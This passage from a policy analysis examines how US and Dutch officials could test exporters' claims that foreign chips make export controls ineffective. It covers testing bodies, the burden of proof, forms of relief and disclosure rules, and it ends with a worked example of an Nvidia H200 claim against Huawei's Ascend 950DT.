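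Panels can work faster. The research behind the 1996 computer decision had to be done in only three months, though it relied heavily on company data. In December 2000 GAO recommended that Commerce, together with Defense, Energy and State, convene a panel of experts on computer controls. Energy agreed. Commerce and Defense said they were already reviewing the same issues, but gave GAO no documents to show it. GAO then suggested that Congress require the panel.

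### Auditors and intelligence agencies

GAO does not need Commerce's approval to publish, and exporters have little influence over it. Its audits of the computer thresholds between 1998 and 2002 were the most useful public checks on industry evidence in that period. But it published the first audit 32 months after the 1996 rules took effect, when US firms had already shipped the machines. GAO also depends on access to documents, and the National Security Council refused to show it papers for that audit. It is better suited to checking whether officials tested a claim than to testing the claim.

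Intelligence agencies can learn things that no company will tell BIS, such as how many working chips a Chinese factory produces or which of them go to the army. They also have no sales to protect, but they may have other interests. In the 1990s the National Security Agency judged the quality of foreign encryption while benefiting from the controls on American encryption. It kept most of its findings secret, so exporters could not correct any mistakes.

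Secrecy is easier to justify for estimates of chip production than for tests of chip performance. Publishing an exact figure for Huawei's output might reveal an agent or an intercepted message. Test results showing how fast an Ascend chip runs would reveal much less, particularly when Huawei advertises the chip's speed. The government could publish the test results but only a range for production, and show the full evidence to cleared members of Congress.

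### National laboratories and the AI testing centre

The Energy Department's laboratories are the strongest candidates to test foreign chips. They run some of the world's largest computers and know how a system behaves after months of use. They also have contacts abroad. In 2000 Los Alamos staff told GAO that they communicated with people who were building clusters and working on the same technical problems. The Livermore laboratory had just analysed the effects of decontrolling computers between 2,000 and 40,000 MTOPS, and warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

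That history is a precedent for asking a laboratory to test a Huawei system. The Energy Department also has a vote on the export review board, so the results would reach one of the board's voting members. The laboratories have commercial ties, because they buy their supercomputers from American companies. Livermore's El Capitan, for example, runs on AMD chips. But a laboratory earns nothing when AMD sells a chip to China, and it can publish its method so that other laboratories can repeat the test.

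The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is another possibility. Its tasks include assessing foreign AI systems and the state of international competition in AI. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI has more experience with models than with hardware, but it could help design a fair comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's chips by choosing the models that a laboratory should train and run on both.

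CAISI is less independent than its scientific work might suggest. Its parent agency answers to the Secretary who promotes AI exports and rules on foreign availability. CAISI also works closely with American AI developers, who have their own reasons to want Chinese rivals short of chips.

### How the Netherlands deals with ASML

The Dutch government has a harder time checking industry evidence than the American government does, because no other Dutch company makes lithography machines comparable to ASML's or has a reason to challenge its evidence. In the United States, Anthropic and cloud companies sometimes dispute what Nvidia says.

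The Dutch minister for foreign trade, who also promotes Dutch exports, is responsible for licences under a 2021 European Union regulation. The regulation requires officials to consider international obligations, foreign and security policy, the buyer's intended use and the risk of diversion. They may take foreign suppliers into account, but there is no equivalent of Part 768. When the government announced its lithography controls in March 2023, it gave three aims: keeping Dutch technology out of undesirable uses such as weapons, avoiding strategic dependence on other countries, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. A claim that China will build its own machines is directly relevant to the third aim, so ASML can make it without proving that such machines exist.

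ASML also has considerable bargaining power. In March 2024, after ASML raised the possibility of expanding abroad, the Dutch government announced €2.5 billion to improve housing, transport and education around the company's home city. Parliament can question the minister, but it has limited information. Reuters reported in January 2025 that the government had left most of ASML's sales to China out of its public figures on dual-use exports.

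Yet the Netherlands has tightened its controls several times. In September 2024 it extended its licence requirement to two older immersion machines that the United States already controlled. ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances, perhaps because it would rather apply for licences in The Hague than in Washington. American pressure, rather than a domestic body that tests ASML's claims, has been the main counterweight to the company. The Dutch system is quick and can use ASML's unmatched technical knowledge, but outsiders learn very little about how the minister weighs the company's evidence. The American procedure is better in principle because a claimant must meet published criteria and the Secretary must publish a finding, but BIS has rarely used it.

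### Assessing foreign supply with allies

Allied governments can get evidence that Washington lacks. South Korea can ask Samsung and SK Hynix how much memory they sold to Chinese buyers. Taiwan can ask TSMC about suspicious orders, and the Netherlands can ask ASML which Chinese factories still need its engineers. Together these answers would provide more evidence about Huawei's future output than Nvidia can.

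In 2022 Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, and Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, proposed a new export control forum of technologically advanced democracies. It could assess foreign supply jointly, which the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot easily do while Russia is a member. Each ally would have a company to protect, but the companies' interests differ. Japan could question ASML's claims about lithography, since Nikon makes competing machines, and the United States could question Tokyo Electron's claims about etching.

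BIS is poorly prepared to organise this. It admits in its annual report that allies' controls on chipmaking equipment still do not match American ones. Several people told Bloomberg that the office BIS set up to work with allies was completely vacant in April 2026.

### Dividing the work

No single body in the table is both independent and knowledgeable enough, but officials can split a claim into parts. A Department of Energy laboratory could test quality. Intelligence agencies and the Office of Technology Evaluation could jointly estimate output, using allied data where they can get it. The Department of Defense could estimate China's military need. The Secretary of Commerce would still decide, but would have to explain to Congress any departure from those findings, and GAO could check the record afterwards. The exporter would supply evidence at the start and could comment on the test method,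 but would not choose the testers.

This would be slower than letting Commerce decide alone. A laboratory could not finish within four months if it first had to find a Huawei system and learn its software. A small permanent team could finish in time by testing each new Chinese chip when it appeared, before any exporter filed a claim. The team would cost money even in years without a claim, but its results would also help BIS set thresholds.

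Specialists would still move between the laboratories, BIS and the chip companies, because few people understand these systems well. Requiring them to disclose past employers and barring them from judging evidence from recent ones would reduce the resulting conflicts of interest. A complete ban on hiring people with industry experience would leave the government with testers who could not tell a weak chip from a badly configured one.

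## What exporters should have to prove, and for how long relief should last

Independent testing won't prevent a bad decision if an exporter can win permanent relief by submitting only a brochure and a forecast. Those who judge claims of foreign availability also need rules on what exporters must prove, how much they may sell if they succeed, and what must be made public. Part 768, the existing procedure, contains some of these rules, and recent bills and letters from Congress contain others. The rest have no known sponsor, so the case for them is inferred from how earlier claims went wrong.

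### Sharing the burden of proof

An exporter needs only "reasonable evidence" to start a review under Part 768, and if the claim has little support, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks for more evidence itself. BIS can recommend a positive finding only when the evidence demonstrates all four criteria, so the control stays if the evidence is evenly balanced.

This split is fair because Nvidia knows which orders it lost but can't estimate how many chips China's army needs. The procedure's weakness is that exporters don't have to use it. Computer makers in 2002 and Nvidia in 2026 got looser rules without it, and a stricter Part 768 would give companies even more reason to ask informally. The same standard of proof should therefore apply whenever officials loosen a control because of foreign supply, although nobody appears to have proposed this.

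| Rule | Failure it prevents | Main cost | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence on quality and quantity | Officials treat one good sample as proof of a large supply | Exporters rarely know a rival's output | Already in Part 768 |
| Independent test of the foreign product | Claims rest on brochures | Systems are expensive and hard to buy | Optional in Part 768; a duty to test is an inference |
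| Disclosure of funding and sales at stake | Officials mistake one industry's evidence for several sources | Officials may dismiss sound evidence because of who paid | Inference |
| Signed certification, with penalties for lies | Careless or dishonest claims | Companies may keep useful guesses to themselves | In use for other facts; applying it to foreign rivals is an inference |
| Deduction for rivals' output that depends on controlled inputs | Smuggling strengthens the case for decontrol | BIS may overrate its own enforcement | Part 768 asks for the data; the deduction is an inference |

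BIS publishes examples of useful evidence for each criterion. For quality, they include a sample of the foreign product, a user's records and a comparison by an independent laboratory. For quantity, they include spare factory capacity and a market analysis with five or six years of sales.

BIS accepts evidence that a country isn't trying to buy a product in the West as a sign that it already has enough, which could mislead officials who are judging AI chips. In May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had American approval to buy H200s but had received none, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). The Chinese government was limiting purchases while its companies were short of computing power, but Nvidia could present the lack of deliveries as a sign of plentiful Chinese supply. A government's refusal to buy should count for much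 less than a refusal by the customers themselves.

An exporter can also bias a laboratory test by choosing the task. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for instance, should come much closer to the H200 at generating text than at training models. BIS should set the tasks before testing starts and choose them to match the purpose of the control.

Disclosing funding would have helped in 2001, when the Commerce Department heard the computer industry's case from several sources that looked separate but had the same interest. Part 768 calls for claimants to estimate the economic impact of the control, but not to reveal who paid for their studies. The duty to disclose funding should also apply to companies that want tighter controls, such as Anthropic.

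### Signed claims and controlled parts

At the Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Elizabeth Warren accused Jensen Huang of lying to the public and to investors, and perhaps to regulators, to justify chip sales to China (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Whether or not she is right, the legal consequences of a false claim depend on who hears it. Knowingly lying to officials is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison, but a chief executive who exaggerates a rival's strength on television breaks no export rule. A signed certification would put the claim before officials and name the person responsible for it.

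The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could require exporters to certify their claims about a rival's chips, as it already does for claims about American supply. The GAIN AI Act, as printed in the Congressional Record (2025), would have made exporters certify that American buyers had a right of first refusal on advanced chips. It passed the Senate, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Lawfare. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks (2026), says its core principles then went into the January 2026 rule on the H200. Under that rule, exporters certify that their sales won't delay American orders, and BIS "will routinely confirm the accuracy" of what they certify.

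Criminal penalties deter lies, but they don't prevent honest mistakes in forecasts. The companies that predicted large numbers of Itanium servers in 2002 may have believed their forecasts. If a wrong forecast could bring an investigation, companies would stop offering forecasts, including useful ones. A certification should therefore cover present facts, such as a lost order or a test result, and forecasts need a different check.

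Under Part 768, BIS also asks claimants to list any controlled American parts in the foreign product and describe how far it depends on American technology, but doesn't require either. BIS could use that list to deduct any output that would stop if the United States and its allies enforced their existing controls. For Huawei, it would deduct chips that need smuggled memory, but not chips with Chinese memory. BIS might, however, keep deducting supply that it had repeatedly failed to stop. A time limit would reduce this risk by requiring BIS to count chips with smuggled parts if those parts were still arriving after two years of serious enforcement.

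### The exporters' objection

Exporters answer, with some justification, that a heavy burden of proof leaves useless controls in place for years. SEMI had good evidence on Chinese etching tools in 2014, and its members still waited 26 months for full decontrol. Officials also tend to underestimate how much work proof takes. BIS expected the H200 rule to bring in 100 more licence applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. An exporter could hardly collect data on foundry capacity, American orders and Chinese cloud customers in that time. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warns clients of added compliance burdens and "certification risk" in the full title of its note *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

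Nvidia can afford this work, but a small toolmaker may not be able to. The government should pay for such firms' laboratory tests, which it would need anyway to check their claims.

The burden of proof should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. BIS can't get back 100,000 H200s if it wrongly approves their sale. After wrongly refusing a sale, it can still approve the next one, although the exporter may lose a customer for good. A claim about decades-old equipment in wide use, such as the cobalt machines that BIS stopped controlling in 2023, needs less proof than a claim about chips that could double a rival's computing power.

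Missed deadlines need a remedy as well. Part 768 gives the Secretary of Commerce four months to decide, but an exporter gets nothing if the Secretary takes longer. BIS could then let the exporter sell a small fixed quantity until the decision comes. Companies might file weak claims hoping for a delay, so the allowance should apply only to claims BIS has accepted for review.

Exporters could also ask why relief should expire if controls don't. Congress is moving towards a minimum term for controls rather than an expiry date. The AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the chip bills that Senate and House leaders want to attach to the annual defence bill, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, as Faisal reported. A minimum term keeps officials from trading the control away in a negotiation, but it would also keep the control in place if Huawei caught up sooner. A fixed date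 for a published review would be better than automatic expiry, because chips sold after a control lapses through neglect can't be recalled.

### How much exporters may sell, and for how long

Relief can take three forms.

| Relief | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full decontrol | The rival makes a comparable product in large numbers from parts that nobody can withhold | Officials rarely go back |
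| Licence for a set quantity | The rival can replace some American sales | Many small licences add up to decontrol |
| Exception that lapses unless renewed | Supply is sufficient now but may not last | Buyers stock up before it ends |

Decontrol should cover only products that perform no better than the foreign product in the claim. Part 768 already requires the Secretary, when decontrolling an item, to decontrol similar, less capable items. In 2015 relief also reached more capable items, because the etching control had no upper limit and officials deleted all of it. That case suggests a rule that American products stay controlled if they outperform the tested foreign one, which would have prevented the wider relief.

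The second form exists today for exporters that claim foreign availability after BIS refuses them a licence. Under Part 768, the Secretary will not approve the licence if the approval "would itself render the U.S. export control ineffective".

The invented processors from the first section illustrate the safeguard. The controlled country's military needs 50,000 a year, and the foreign B1 factory has 8,000 to spare. An American firm asks to sell 2,000 of its own and argues that a refusal is pointless because the buyer can get 2,000 B1s instead. That is right for one sale, but if 25 exporters make the same argument, each citing the same 8,000 spare B1s, together they would sell the military all 50,000 processors it needs. The control would then have no effect, even though the foreign factory could have supplied only 8,000. So the Secretary has to refuse later applications that would have been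 harmless alone.

Part 768 has no method for counting approved sales against the rival's spare output. BIS could keep a ledger, subtract each approved sale from that output, and close the ledger when nothing is left, which in the example would happen after four licences. Exporters would race to file first under this system, so BIS might have to divide the quantity among them.

Nobody seems to have proposed the third form for foreign availability, but the Itanium case is a strong argument for it. The 2002 threshold outlasted the forecast behind it because no official had to revisit it. Part 768 lets BIS reopen a finding when conditions change but doesn't require it to. If an exception lapsed after a year, the exporter would have to apply to renew it, and the exporter has the most reason to do so. A year is about right for AI chips, since Huawei and Nvidia each release new models about that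 often.

When an exception is set to expire, customers who fear losing their supply may switch to a rival early, and those who stay may hoard, as Chinese buyers of Samsung's memory did before American controls took effect. To limit hoarding, the exception also needs a cap on quantity.

### A threshold that follows Huawei

In July 2025 John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee, proposed that Commerce stop setting chip limits by reference to American products. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) suggested a "floating technical benchmark", slightly above what Chinese companies could make. His August letter, also from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), explained how this would work:

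1. Each year the intelligence agencies assess which chips China can make at commercial scale, and how many.
2. BIS sets limits slightly above the best of them on processing performance, performance density, the speed of links between chips and memory bandwidth.
3. It approves or refuses licences so that China's total computing power, including imports, stays within 10% of America's.

Much would depend on the size of the margin, which Moolenaar did not specify. If it were 10%, the memory bandwidth limit in August 2025 would have been 3,520 gigabytes per second, because Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had 3,200. Nvidia's H20 has 4,000, so the proposal would have banned it for its faster memory even though it has less than a fifth of the 910C's processing performance. Once Huawei made the 950DT at scale, the limit would rise to 4,400. The H20 would then pass the bandwidth test,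 but the H200, at 4,800, would still fail.

Unlike the discretionary changes of 1999 to 2002, this would tie relief to existing supply. It would also answer the exporters' objection, because a limit would rise without a company filing a claim. But people could manipulate it. Huawei benefits when Nvidia can't sell in China, so it has a reason to hide its progress and keep the threshold low. Chinese AI companies want a higher threshold and might welcome reports of a new chip that Huawei makes only in small batches. Nvidia could design a chip that stays under all four limits and excels at something BIS doesn't measure, as it did with the H20's memory in 2023. Officials could also redefine "commercial scale" to get the answer they wanted.

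The 10% cap would stop companies from selling unlimited numbers of weaker chips, but it could still allow many imports. Moolenaar's letter cites a forecast of up to 200,000 Huawei chips in 2025 and about 14 million AI chips for American companies. If the cap applied to that year alone and every chip counted equally, China could add 1.4 million chips, and 1.2 million of them could be imports, six times Huawei's forecast output. The cap would also rise whenever American companies bought more chips, regardless of how many Huawei made.

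Discretion is easier to influence, since an exporter has to persuade only a few people, and the President can use the threshold in a trade negotiation. According to ArentFox Schiff, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler defended the H200 decision by saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology", a principle that would justify almost any limit. But discretion also lets officials correct an absurd result, such as a ban on the H20 because of one measurement.

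Combining a formula with discretion would keep some of the benefits of both. BIS would calculate the threshold by formula and publish it, and the Secretary could depart from it only with written reasons. Lobbyists would then focus on the departures, but outsiders could see how often the Secretary made them and whom they helped.

### What to publish, and when

Part 768 requires more explanation for keeping a control than for dropping one. Under eCFR's *§ 768.7 Procedures*, a President who overrides a finding of foreign availability must publish the basis for that decision and an estimate of its economic impact. When the Secretary decontrols a product, the Secretary only has to publish a notice announcing it, so the 2015 etching notice could leave out the supplier's name and every production figure. The Secretary should also have to publish an estimate of how much relief would harm security.

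Companies need to keep some of their evidence confidential, so a claimant could file two versions, as parties in trade cases do. Only officials would see customers' names and prices. The public version would name the foreign product, describe the test and give its results. Rivals and researchers could then comment, ideally for at least 30 days instead of the 15 that BIS allowed in 2014.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would require Commerce to make certifications and give Congress 30 days' notice before approving licences for advanced chips to countries of concern, according to FDD Action (2026). Because the Act would inform only Congress, lawmakers could question a weak forecast before the chips left, but engineers outside government couldn't.

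Officials sometimes have good reasons for secrecy and speed. A public estimate of Huawei's memory supply might expose an intelligence source or show Huawei that a smuggling route was known. Advance notice of a new restriction lets buyers stock up. This second reason doesn't apply to relief, because buyers have no reason to rush for a chip that will soon be easier to get. BIS therefore has a stronger case for skipping public comment when it tightens a control than when it loosens one. Exporters lose sales during a comment period, but 30 days is short compared with the four months a review takes.

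Publication would also let GAO score forecasts. A company or official who predicts foreign supply would state the product, the number and the date, and GAO could compare the prediction with what happened. Journalists already do something like this informally. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) compared what Huang told Congress with his earlier statements. A formal record would also cover officials, and future decision-makers could use it to judge whose forecasts to trust.

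Commerce's forecast of 200,000 Huawei chips for 2025 shows why the wording matters. The forecast and the much higher later estimates could both be right, because Moolenaar's letter describes the forecast as the number Huawei could make "indigenously", while many of the chips in the higher estimates contained parts from TSMC.

Some forecasts can't be scored. If a company warns that a control will create a rival and officials then drop the control, nobody can tell whether the warning was correct. Forecasters who know that GAO is scoring them may also use vague phrases like "in the coming years". BIS could discourage this by disregarding any forecast that lacks a number and a date.

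### A worked claim: the Ascend 950DT and the H200

Suppose that in January 2027 Nvidia asks BIS to decontrol the H200, arguing that Huawei's 950DT makes the control ineffective. The table shows how the claim would be handled under Part 768 with the stricter rules of proof added.

| Step | Evidence | Likely result | If the claim fails here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Legal basis of the control | Uncertain | Nvidia must ask for a change of policy instead |
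| Complete claim | Named chip, test data, funding, sales at stake, signature | Pass | BIS returns it |
| Available in fact | Deliveries to Chinese customers | Pass | No relief |
| Non-US source | Teardowns of new chips, list of suppliers | Pass for chips with Chinese memory | No relief; allies enforce controls on parts |
| Comparable quality | Training and text generation on large clusters of both chips | Fail on training | Relief only for weaker American chips |
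| Sufficient quantity | Huawei's output and China's military need | Depends on the need | A set quantity at most |

Part 768 doesn't cover these chips, because it applies only to national security controls and BIS controls the chips for regional stability reasons. The proposed *AI OVERWATCH Act* would add another obstacle by writing a licence requirement for covered chips into the 2018 export control law. BIS couldn't remove a statutory requirement by making a finding under a regulation.

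If BIS accepted the claim anyway, Nvidia would need far more evidence than it has offered in public. Huang's December statement to the Senate doesn't name any foreign chips, so it would not count as a complete claim. Nvidia could name customers who chose Huawei, and a national laboratory would run the tests.

The claim would most likely fail on quality. The 950DT has half the H200's processing power, so the same training run would need about twice as many chips, and Huawei's software would have to keep them working together. BIS could still find that the 950DT matched American chips with a TPP of up to 8,000 and a bandwidth of up to 4,000, which would lift the controls on the H20 but not the H200. Nvidia could file again once Huawei ships the Ascend 960, which should come close to the H200's processing power.

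If the 950DT did better than expected and passed the tests, the claim would depend on whether Huawei could make enough of them to meet China's needs. Huawei's 2026 output of 950DTs with Chinese memory is equivalent to about 121,000 H200s. The claim would succeed if the Defense Department put China's military need at 100,000 H200s a year, but fail if it put the need at 150,000 or if BIS counted commercial demand.

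If Nvidia failed to show that foreign chips were available in sufficient quantity, it might ask for a licence to sell a fixed number. The count of available substitutes would start near zero, because Huawei sells every chip it makes. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's H200s can't simply order Huawei's 950DTs instead, so refusing the licence does restrict its supply.

If the claim passed every step, BIS would have to recommend a positive finding. The President could override it while American officials negotiated with China to end the supply, but China has no reason to agree. Without progress in the talks, BIS would probably have to drop the national security control after six months. Under Part 768, that decontrol would have no end date. The stricter rules would instead give Nvidia a one-year exception for a limited number of chips no better than the H200, and Blackwell chips would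 stay under control. To renew the exception, Nvidia would have to show that Huawei's output still covered the military need.
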